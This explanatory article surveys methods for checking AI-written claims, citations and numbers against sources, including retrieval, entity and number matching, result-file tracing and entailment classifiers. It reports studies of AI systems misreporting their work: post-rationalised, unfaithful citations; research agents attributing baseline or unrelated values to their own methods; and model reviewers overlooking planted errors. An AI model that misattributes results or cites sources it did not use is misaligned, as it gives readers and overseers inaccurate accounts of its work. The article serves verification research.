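| B. "The bridge closed to traffic after a flood and reopened within a week." | bridge, closed, traffic, flood | 4 | 12.9 |
| C. "The Marfield tunnel closed to traffic in 1987 after a flood weakened a nearby bridge." | all six | 6 | 25.1 |

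Only passage A supports the claim, but it shares the fewest words. Passage B is about a bridge in another town.

BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, improves on a simple count by giving rare words more weight. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives it in its usual form. The score of a passage is the sum, over all the search terms t, of

IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg)).

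IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is the weight of the term t. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain t. Rarer terms have higher weights.

The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. f is the number of times the term occurs in the passage. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repetition adds to the score. With k₁ at 1.2, a second occurrence in a passage of average length raises the term's contribution by only 38%, and the contribution never exceeds 2.2 times the term's weight. L is the length of the passage, and L_avg is the average length. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how strongly the formula marks down long passages, which are more likely to contain the term by chance.

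In the example, suppose "Marfield" occurs in 10 passages, "1987" in 50, "flood" in 300, "bridge" and "traffic" in 400 each, and "closed" in 500. Their weights are then 6.9, 5.3, 3.5, 3.2 for both "bridge" and "traffic", and 3.0. If b is 0, so that passage length doesn't affect the score, a term that occurs once contributes its weight. Passage A scores 6.9 + 5.3 + 3.2 = 15.4, which puts it above B.

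Passage C still ranks first, although it says that a tunnel closed. BM25 ignores word order and the relations between words, so it cannot distinguish support from contradiction either. On a set of scientific claims, Goo and colleagues found that supporting and refuting passages shared almost the same proportion of words with the text they were compared with (0.064 and 0.055). A checker should therefore compare the claim with several of the top passages, because using only the first would make it reject a supported claim based on the passage about the tunnel.

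### Why names and numbers identify a passage

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) measured how well different kinds of words distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They had a search agent, a model that looks up documents before it answers, attempt 830 questions eight times each. For every answer, they calculated the share of its words that occurred in the best-matching document the agent had retrieved. This share averaged 0.080 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The gap was 0.145 for tokens made of digits, such as years and codes, 0.092 for capitalised names and only 0.010 for common words. Common words appear in both right and wrong answers, whereas an unusual name or number is unlikely to match unless the agent found the right document.

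Kook and colleagues also tested whether the gap depends on which documents are used. When they paired each answer with documents from another attempt at the same question, the gap stayed at 0.080. It fell to 0.025 with documents from a different question and to 0.002 with random words. The overlap therefore shows that an answer and a document concern the same question, but it doesn't identify one document among several on the same subject. It also doesn't show that the answer is right. When they used the overlap to choose among the eight attempts, it failed on 26 of the 616 questions that at least one attempt had answered correctly. In 24 of those cases, the chosen answer drew a wrong conclusion from documents on the right topic.

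Giving rare terms more weight causes a problem when the claim gets one of them wrong. If the report had put the closure of the Marfield bridge in 1978, passage A, which contradicts that date, would lose the 5.3 points for the year and fall to 10.1, below the passage about the other town. The claim would probably still fail, but the program would report that it had found no support instead of a contradiction. Searching by the subject's name alone, as in *LLMpedia*, avoids this but returns many more irrelevant passages.

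### Ranking passages by meaning

Keyword search can't connect "shut" with "closed". Many programs reduce words to their stems, which would match "flooding" with "flood" and add 3.5 points to passage A, but synonyms need something else. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers (768 of them in the model that Pavlíček and colleagues use) and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program treats the lists as vectors and ranks passages by cosine similarity,

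similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Embedding similarity can be too tolerant of changes in wording. *LMLineage* includes a test that replaced up to 75% of a text's tokens at random. Measures of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.26, while embedding similarity fell only to 0.95. The paper presents this as an advantage of embeddings. But unless the replacements happened to be synonyms, they changed the text's meaning, and the embedding score barely reflected that change.

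A hybrid search combines both rankings. Pavlíček and colleagues take the top 40 passages from each and give every passage 1/(60 + r) points per list, where r is its rank in that list, so passages that rank well in both come out on top. Another small model then processes the claim together with each candidate and reorders the candidates, and the best eight or fewer go to the judge. These models are learned, but none gives a verdict on the claim.

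### From a missed passage to a false rejection

If the search misses the supporting passage, even a perfect comparison will find no support. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of supported claims, and the comparison recognises the support in 90% of those cases. Then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of supported claims pass because of the right passage. The search accounts for 20 of the missing 28 percentage points and the comparison for 8, so improving the comparison alone could not raise the figure above 80%. A few more claims may pass because the comparison mistakes an unrelated passage for support.

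The loss grows when a sentence contains several claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) accepts a claim only if all of its parts are supported. If each of four parts passes 72% of the time and errors are independent, all four pass only 27% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because parts of one sentence often rest on the same passage.

Measured retrieval rates vary widely. Goo and colleagues searched research papers for passages that people had marked as supporting an answer. *FDARxBench* (2026) uses drug labels, and *AB-RAG* (2026) includes a test with a small pool of passages for each question. Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for the evidence behind claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two fact-checking datasets with marked evidence. In the table, a Wikipedia search counts as a success only if the passages sent to the judge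 contained a complete set of evidence.

| Text searched | Passages considered | Keywords | Embeddings | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | first | 69% | | |
| Research papers | top five | 87% | | |
| Drug labels, single facts | first | 56% | 42% | 58% |
| Small pool of passages | top five | 74% | 93% | 88% |
| Wikipedia, FEVER | up to eight | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 | up to eight | 69% | 92% | 89% |

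No matching method is best in every case. Keyword matching works well on drug labels, presumably because the labels use fixed terms and standard section headings, but it works badly when the claim is a paraphrase. For the quarter of Goo and colleagues' items that shared the fewest words with their source, the keyword method BM25 ranked the right passage first only 31% of the time, compared with 53% for a language model.

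Checking a claim against more passages makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but also that an unsupported claim passes. In the research papers, the right passage was among the top three 83% of the time and among the top five 87%. If the comparison recognises support 90% of the time, checking five passages instead of one would raise the share of supported claims that pass from 62% to 78%. If it also wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant passages, and these errors are independent, an unsupported claim checked against five passages has about a 10% chance of passing.

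Pavlíček and colleagues saw something similar when they moved from small stores of selected passages to all of Wikipedia. Their judge, a 9-billion-parameter language model, correctly classified 24 of the 34 FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" when it used the small stores, but only 6 when it used all of Wikipedia. The search now returned pages on the subject, and the judge usually classified them as supporting or refuting the claim. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since the people who labelled the claims could easily have missed evidence in Wikipedia.

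A missed passage doesn't always cause a false rejection. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, the best search method had a recall of 53% for the marked section in its top ten passages. OpenAI's o4-mini still had a verification score of 0.904 with the search, compared with 0.988 when it was given the marked section. Either other sections often contained the same information, or the model reached the right verdict without it.

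Saving every passage a program compares lets readers tell search errors from comparison errors. Pavlíček and colleagues saved these passages. In their small stores, where evidence was easy to find, the judge had all the evidence for 56 of the 62 errors on claims with evidence, so improving the search would not have corrected those 56.

### Claims that need two passages

Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, a second that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, so neither keyword search nor embedding search is likely to rank it high.

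The usual success rates can hide searches that find only some of the needed evidence. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore reports both Hit@k, the share of queries for which the top k passages contain at least one needed piece of evidence, and Full@k, the share for which they contain all of it. If a search finds each of two passages 80% of the time, independently, it finds at least one 96% of the time but both only 64% of the time. The check must then compare the claim with both passages together.

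One solution is to search in steps, first for the founder of Acme and then for Mira's birthplace. A language model normally has to write the second query, and searching in steps may not help. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several such methods. When they searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 128 claims, a single search found complete evidence for 109. A method that planned its questions in advance found complete evidence for only three more, and it made more than four times as many model calls. An agent that chose its own searches ended with complete evidence for 85. A larger model might search better.

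Treating every claim as a one-passage claim can also lower accuracy. Oomen and colleagues send claims that need inference to GPT-4o, which gathers supporting facts and reasons from them. When they sent all claims to the small classifiers instead, average balanced accuracy on five datasets fell from 74.6% to 67.2%. A pipeline without a model for such claims can still set them aside for a person if it can recognise them.

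### Citations that the model did not use

A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Suppose the answer is that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the model cites a document that says so, the citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is also incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced what the model wrote. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

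Khan and Bhuyan tested whether copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage would change which passage the model cited. A 7-billion-parameter model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had cited an article about Ledger. They copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 3%. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search did about as badly or slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. However, their test measures how often a planted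 phrase changes the citation, which is not quite the same as how often the model ignores its sources in ordinary use.

A source check does not depend on whether the model used the document. The article about Ledger supports the answer even if the model never read it. Comparing texts cannot establish that a citation records how the model reached its answer, as a reader might assume.

Post-rationalisation affects where a checker should look, because another document may support a claim that the cited passage doesn't. Kabra and colleagues compare extracted passages with the cited document by the share of five-word sequences they have in common. If they share none, the program searches the other retrieved documents and changes the citation when it finds an overlap above 70%. Goo and colleagues use BM25 to propose a replacement citation and a classifier to confirm it. In one of their examples,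 a claim about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information cites a passage only about models training on sensitive data, and the program moves the citation to a passage about such attacks. They report that most of the claims they correctly flagged had no support in any of the documents supplied. A checker that searches all the documents from the start will accept the claim about attacks without noticing the wrong citation, so it needs to record separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether any source does.

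## Can numbers and names be checked by rule?

Once a program has found the passage behind a claim, the comparison that takes the least computation is checking whether the claim's names and numbers also occur there. Names and numbers suit this test because writers rarely paraphrase them. A writer can replace "closed" with "shut", for example, but has to keep 1987 as it is.

### Counting the names that occur in the source

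Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, applied the test to news summaries. One machine-written summary compared coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with coffee drinking in the UK, which the article never mentioned. To catch such errors, they ran a named-entity recogniser, a small trained model that marks the names of people, places and organisations, and looked up each name in the source. The score is

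precision-source = (names in the summary that occur in the source) / (all names in the summary).

The coffee summary scores 2/3.

A program that checks names must accept partial matches, because a source may shorten "Barack Obama" to "Obama". Nan and colleagues count a name as found if any part of it occurs in the source, apart from words like "the". That rule would also accept "Michelle Obama" when the article mentions only Barack Obama, and "Harvard University" when the article mentions any university. Nan and colleagues checked ten human-written summaries by hand and found no matching errors, but ten is too few to rule these cases out.

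An unmatched name isn't always an error either. In XSum, a dataset of news articles, only 79% of the names in the human-written summaries occur in the source. Each summary is an article's first sentence, and the source is the rest of the article, which often doesn't repeat the names.

The test is still in use. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies it to summaries of Indian court judgments and notes that the test's accuracy depends on the entity recogniser. The test would also give a perfect score to a summary that swapped the winning and losing parties.

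### Rounding and units

Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numerals because the same value can take so many forms. A program can handle most of these forms if it rounds the source's value to the precision of the claim. If a filing gives 2,854,645 shares and the report gives "2.85 million", the two match because they differ by less than half a unit in the report's last digit. Any other number in the filing between 2,845,000 and 2,855,000 would also match, so a match is weaker evidence when the writer rounds more coarsely.

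The program also has to allow for different units. A result file may store 0.0804 where the paper prints 8.04%, so the program has to try the stored value both as it is and multiplied by 100. Financial tables often give amounts in thousands, sometimes without a label. In the United States, large investment managers report their holdings each quarter on Form 13F, where values were in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have been in dollars since. A program that accepts either unit will find more true matches, but it will also miss errors of a factor of 1,000. One AI agent made such an error when it read $542 as $0.54 million.

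### The right number for the wrong thing

A summary can be wrong even if all its names and numbers come from the source. Li and colleagues give the example of an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US regulator approved in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. If a summary dates the approval to 2014, every name and number in it still appears in the article.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in finance by putting 540 questions about US regulatory filings to agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. The GPT-6 agent answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of a single member firm. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

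Zhu and colleagues check each number separately for value and binding. A number passes on value if its digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is correct. It passes on binding if it refers to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the answer states. Between 95% and 99% of each agent's numbers passed on value, and between 85% and 95% on binding. The gap was much wider for group holdings like Point72's, where about 91% of numbers passed on value but fewer than half on binding. A common mistake was to give one firm's holding as the group's total.

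Of the numbers that failed any part of the test, 68% to 82% passed on value but failed on binding. Zhu and colleagues include cases where correct arithmetic gave a different result from the reference answer, which are less like the Point72 error. Without those cases, the share is 54% to 72%.

Binding verdicts take a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues wrote 216 rules to extract the reference answers from the filings, and their first scoring program was badly wrong. Fixing it raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 of the claims. The binding rate estimated from the analyst's labels was 88.0% across the three agents, close to the corrected program's 90.6%. But the program can only score questions whose answers someone has already worked out, so it can test agents but can't check a new report.

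Values that appear nowhere in the source can outnumber misplaced ones. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) used a language model to extract details such as the maximum award from documents about British research funding. The model filled in 47 fields that should have stayed empty. In 17 of them it used a real value that belonged to another field, such as the total budget. In the other 30 the value did not occur in the document, so a simple lookup would have caught the error.

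### Comparing each name with a window of evidence

A stricter test compares each name or number with a short stretch of the source instead of the whole document. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe one. For each name, number or noun phrase in an answer, their program retrieves up to five windows of text and picks the most relevant. It then calculates three scores:

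- identity, which is 1 if the name or number occurs in the window and otherwise depends on a fuzzy match;
- meaning, which is the embedding similarity of the two texts;
- consistency, which is the count of numbers they share divided by the count of different numbers in either.

The program averages the scores with weights that depend on the type of item. For a name, identity and meaning count for 45% each and consistency for 10%. For a number, consistency counts for half. The program also subtracts a penalty if it detects an explicit contradiction, such as conflicting dates.

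One of the paper's examples asks which of two mountains is taller. The sources give 7,821 metres for Masherbrum and 7,823 for Khunyang Chhish. A model gave both heights correctly but named Masherbrum as the taller. Every name and number in that answer has a match in the right window, and the only error is the word "taller". Correct numbers can also get a low consistency score. The sentence that gives Masherbrum's height also ranks the mountain 22nd in the world and 9th in Pakistan. If the program counts those ranks as numbers, the correct height matches only one of the three numbers in its source sentence and scores 1/3.

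To guard against accidental matches, the program repeats the scoring after each of four small changes and records the lowest result. Three affect only punctuation, capital letters, spaces and symbols. The fourth removes the strongest window, which is a harsh test for a claim supported by only one sentence.

Jia and colleagues do not report how well these rules work alone. They used the rules to mark unsupported items in a set of answers, trained language models to reproduce the marks, and tested those models. The best one, based on Llama 2 13B, had an average AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 84.2% for the strongest rival method. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Leaving out the test with small changes lowered the AUROC by 5.5 points, more than leaving out any of the three scores. On one dataset, the model's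 AUROC was 78% for identifying which names and numbers were unsupported, compared with 88% for whole answers. The rules evidently produced useful training labels, but the detector that achieved these results is a language model.

### Tracing a number to a result file

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the most thorough test of number checking by rule. They used the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems, ran experiments and wrote papers. The benchmark's model judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had invented their results or misreported real ones. They could find out because the benchmark publishes every file the agents produced.

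The checker goes through a paper and extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It ignores plain integers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things. It then searches for the extracted numbers in the agent's machine-written result files and logs. It doesn't search the agent's code or notes, because a number the agent typed into them isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

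The first step is value matching. If the paper prints a value v with d decimal places, a stored value u matches when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u. One paper gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contains 0.87487. The difference is 0.00003, within the limit of 0.00005.

The next step compares words. The checker collects the content words around the number in the paper, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It also collects the words in the stored value's label and file path. If C is the set of claim words and E the set of entry words, the context score is

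s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

which is the number of shared words divided by a term that grows with the size of both sets. Suppose that a paper reports the relative error of a learned encoder over three seeds, and that the claim's six content words are "learned", "encoder", "relative", "error", "three" and "seeds". A stored value has the five words "results", "encoder", "relative", "error" and "mean". They share three words and have eight different words between them, so

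s = 3 / (√8 × √6) = 0.43.

The checker requires a score of at least 0.12, which is low. If the stored value belonged to a baseline model instead, with "baseline" in place of "encoder", the two sets would share two words out of nine and score 2 / (√9 × √6) = 0.27, which also passes. The right entry therefore gets a higher context score when both entries contain the value, but the checker can accept the wrong entry when it is the only one that contains the value.

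The last step is the decoy test. The checker generates ten decoys by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker looks up each decoy with the same surrounding words and keeps its best context score. It certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all ten decoys. If a file contains hundreds of similar results with similar labels, some decoy will probably score as high, and the match then means little.

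The value 0.8749 passes every step. Its best match has the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and a context score of 0.38, and no decoy scores as high. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. The value matches 24 entries in the agent's files, so a plain lookup would accept it. The best of the 24 is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker doesn't certify 0.1000. The human annotators agreed that 0.1000 was not the encoder's result, though the checker rejected it by a margin of only 0.01.

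### Misplaced values were far more common than missing ones

In a study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, two authors labelled a sample of numbers from 18 papers without seeing the checker's verdicts. They traced 158 of the 211 numbers that reported results to the right entry in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic, and only 6 had no source there. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of untraceable numbers are misattributed in this way.

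One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline run. Another reported an error of 0.045, but that number was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier research, and others probably came from calculations that the agent never saved.

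The table shows how many of the labelled numbers each version of the checker accepted. The last column comes from a separate test that adds one deliberately wrong decoy for each number.

| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 53) | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Same, ignoring bulk data | 158 | 48 | 72% |
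| Same, with context score of at least 0.12 | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Same, with decoy test (the full checker) | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

Value matching is nearly useless here. After weighting, it accepted 87% to 95% of untraceable numbers, depending on the sample. It also accepted 87% of made-up values, because the files contain so many numbers.

The context score accounts for most of the misplaced values caught. Adding the decoy test removed only one more untraceable number and also removed 17 traceable ones. But it reduced the share of decoys accepted from 19% to 1.3%, so it is useful if an agent might invent numbers. These agents seldom did, and someone worried only about misplaced values could leave the test out.

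The full checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). It certified 78 of the 158 traceable numbers in the sample, which deliberately included many certified ones. Across all the numbers in the papers, it finds only about a third of those a person could trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 that it missed. In 13 cases, the right entry fell just short of the required context score, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and their labels diluted the overlap. In 18, another entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a generic label. In the remaining 6, a decoy did as well as the real value.

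Replacing shared words with embedding similarity made the checker worse. On a subset of 129 numbers, it certified 21 instead of 57 at the same precision. General-purpose embeddings are bad at handling abbreviated labels such as "rel_l2_std", in which a few characters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material the annotators had seen: the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the checker did. It also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, all of them real values in the wrong place, while the checker accepted 7.

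On the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, each method was right 89% of the time when it accepted a number. When both accepted the same number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. The checker's search had helped the model by picking out the three entries. Without that search, the model would have had to find the right value among thousands.

The checker can also examine every number in a paper, whereas the benchmark's judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper. The agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86% of those criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers, compared with 76% and 63% for the two OpenAI agents. Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers and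 found that some were traceable.

### A second judge passed twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria to find out how much the integrity verdicts depended on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed 6 of them. Opus passed 12, including 7 that Astra had failed, and failed 1 that Astra had passed.

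When either judge graded a paper more than once, its verdicts on individual criteria agreed at least 93% of the time. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents' papers first, the Anthropic agents' second and the open-weight agents' third.

Opus failed a smaller share of criteria than GPT-6 Astra did for all three groups of agents. The gap was 8.6 percentage points for agents from Opus's own developer, Anthropic, 3.8 for the open-weight agents and 2.2 for OpenAI's. This would fit self-preference, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody checked which judge was right on the disputed criteria.

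All of these results come from one benchmark of computational science, and those about catching errors are based on only 53 untraceable numbers. The annotators had helped write the study, and their task was hard. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 5 labels changed. On a shared set of 48 numbers, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.75, and it rose to 0.89 after one of them revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. The finding that value matching fails is much more certain than the exact percentages, because the test with decoys supports it without human labels.

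### Asking the writer for the calculation

Another weakness of a lookup is that it can flag correct numbers that no file contains, such as a new average calculated from the raw data. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, found that such numbers are common. They had AI agents write and revise papers from the data of ten research projects. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers, and in a random sample almost all were correct values computed from the raw data. A lookup would flag many of these, and it missed most of the few that were wrong.

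PaperAnchor avoids the search by making the writer state where each number comes from. Next to each number, the agent leaves a tag that refers to a short Python function, which Nguyen and Bagci call a recipe. A program runs the recipe and accepts the number if

- the result rounds to the printed value;
- the recipe reads at least one data file, and every file it reads was there before the writing began and hasn't changed;
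- the recipe neither contains the printed value nor rounds its result.

If a paper reports an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the agent gets a message with both values and can correct the text. The program doesn't call a model and usually takes less than a second.

Nguyen and Bagci tested the program on 24 papers in which they had planted 138 errors. When it ran automatically after every edit, the agents corrected every planted error. When the program was only available as a tool, the main agent left as many errors as it did with no check. Model reviewers were no substitute for the program. In a separate test with five wrong numbers in each paper, they quoted the wrong numbers in more than 90% of reviews but lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100.

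A recipe can still calculate the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe counts 14 data series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones, and the number passes the check. Each recipe therefore includes a one-line description that a person can compare with the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues faced the same problem, but here a reader has to compare two short descriptions instead of searching thousands of entries.

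*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a similar rule for showing numbers to users. The software marks a number as verified only if the system has tied it to a record from an authoritative source and the number passes fixed checks when it is displayed. Both methods require the system that writes the text to supply tags or records, so someone who receives a finished report without them can't use either method.

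### Numbers that have to agree with each other

Readers of a published paper often don have its data files, but they can still test whether its numbers are consistent with one another. Psychologists had tools for this well before chatbots. One of them, statcheck, looks for results of statistical tests, which usually consist of a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value. It then recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.03, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because the two-sided p-value should be about 0.08. This error would be serious because the two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result significant.

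In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers checked contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed the conclusion. People evidently misreport numbers often too, which matters when comparing AI-written papers with human ones.

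The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. Suppose 20 people rate a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their mean rating as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of ratings can produce 3.47.

With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so the test would catch about four in five randomly wrong means. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal value is possible and the test catches nothing. It also doesn't apply to quantities such as weight, which don't have to be whole numbers. *Kurate* (2026) mentions a later variant, GRIMMER, which applies the same reasoning to standard deviations. It also notes that each of these tools does only one type of check.

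An inconsistency proves that something in the paper is wrong, even without a source to compare it with, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. If an agent copies the control group's mean, sample size and test result and presents them as the treatment group's, the numbers still agree with each other, and both statcheck and GRIM will pass them.

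## How does an entailment model decide whether a passage supports a claim?

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. It compares whole statements, whereas a program that only looks up names and numbers can't tell which of two mountains is taller.

Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). The passage is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and the model labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The Wikipedia passage about George Harrison entails the claim that he was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and it contradicts the claim that he was 29. It is neutral towards the claim that the album sold well, because it doesn't mention sales.

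These labels reflect ordinary reading more than strict logic. In *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby." They label "I have been in the US" as supported, "Kentucky has the best fried chicken" as impossible to infer, and "I have been in Europe" as contradicted, although the same person could have been to both Kentucky and Europe. A classifier trained on such labels learns to judge claims the same way.

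### Inputs, outputs and training

Most of these classifiers start as a small language model already trained on general text. Zha and colleagues used RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters. The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, the model processes them together, and a final layer produces three probabilities that add up to 1. For the claim that Harrison was 25, the probabilities might be 0.85 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. A source check usually needs only the entailment probability, because contradicted and unmentioned claims both count as unsupported.

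During training, the model receives pairs of texts with known labels, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to give the right label a higher probability. Nobody writes rules about ages or dates, so the model's abilities depend on its examples. The text in SNLI, an early dataset, comes from image captions. VitaminC is based on factual edits to Wikipedia. People wrote claims that one version of an edited sentence supports and the other refutes, which teaches a model to notice small differences.

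An entailment model's accuracy depends a lot on its training data. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers of similar size at spotting inconsistent summaries. The one trained on SNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6%, and the one trained on MNLI and VitaminC reached 72.1%.

### SummaC compares single sentences

Most NLI datasets pair one sentence with another, and early classifiers did badly on whole documents. Laban and colleagues cite an attempt that reached 52% accuracy on summaries, barely better than guessing. In their example, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary. But when they compared the summary's last sentence with each sentence of the document, the highest entailment probability was 0.04.

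The SummaC method therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. The table shows an example with invented scores, using the Harrison passage rewritten as three sentences.

| Claim | "George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943." | "'Wonderwall Music' was released in November 1968." | "It was Harrison's debut solo album." | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born in 1943. | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
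| Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score for each claim and averages them:

(0.91 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.68.

With a threshold of 0.5, the text passes, although its second claim would fail on its own. A weak claim has even less effect on the average of a longer text. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.905. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest score instead, which would be 0.45 in the table, but this also rejects more texts that are consistent. Someone checking citations needs a verdict on each claim, so they can use the last column without averaging.

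The second claim still scores 0.45, although the source supports it, because the classifier never receives both dates at once. A claim that Harrison was 29 might score about the same, because neither sentence alone contradicts it.

Laban and colleagues also tried comparing each claim with blocks of two neighbouring sentences. In this example, the first block would contain both dates. The blocks do not overlap, so dates in the second and third sentences would fall into different blocks. Using two-sentence blocks improved balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

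A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every score in a row instead of only the highest. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal intervals and combines the counts using learned weights. With five intervals instead of 50, the counts for the claim about Harrison's age would be 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0. A single unusually high score matters less in this version, and balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%. But the counts contain no dates, so this version can't combine two facts either. It is also harder to inspect, because a reader can no longer trace a low score to one sentence in the source.

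### TRUE and AlignScore use longer passages

Splitting texts into sentences partly made up for weak training data. With a classifier trained only on MNLI, Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised both scores to 72.1%.

In 2022, *TRUE* tested a much larger classifier that again judged whole texts instead of splitting them. The classifier was based on T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and trained on ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. Its AUROC averaged 81.5%, almost the same as the 81.4% for SummaC, which splits texts and has about 60 million parameters. A smaller version of the T5 classifier reached only 76.8%.

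AlignScore, from 2023, is a compromise. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text to be checked into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages the results. A chunk of that length could hold both of Harrison's dates. But the average can still hide a poorly supported claim, and the program still can't combine facts from different chunks.

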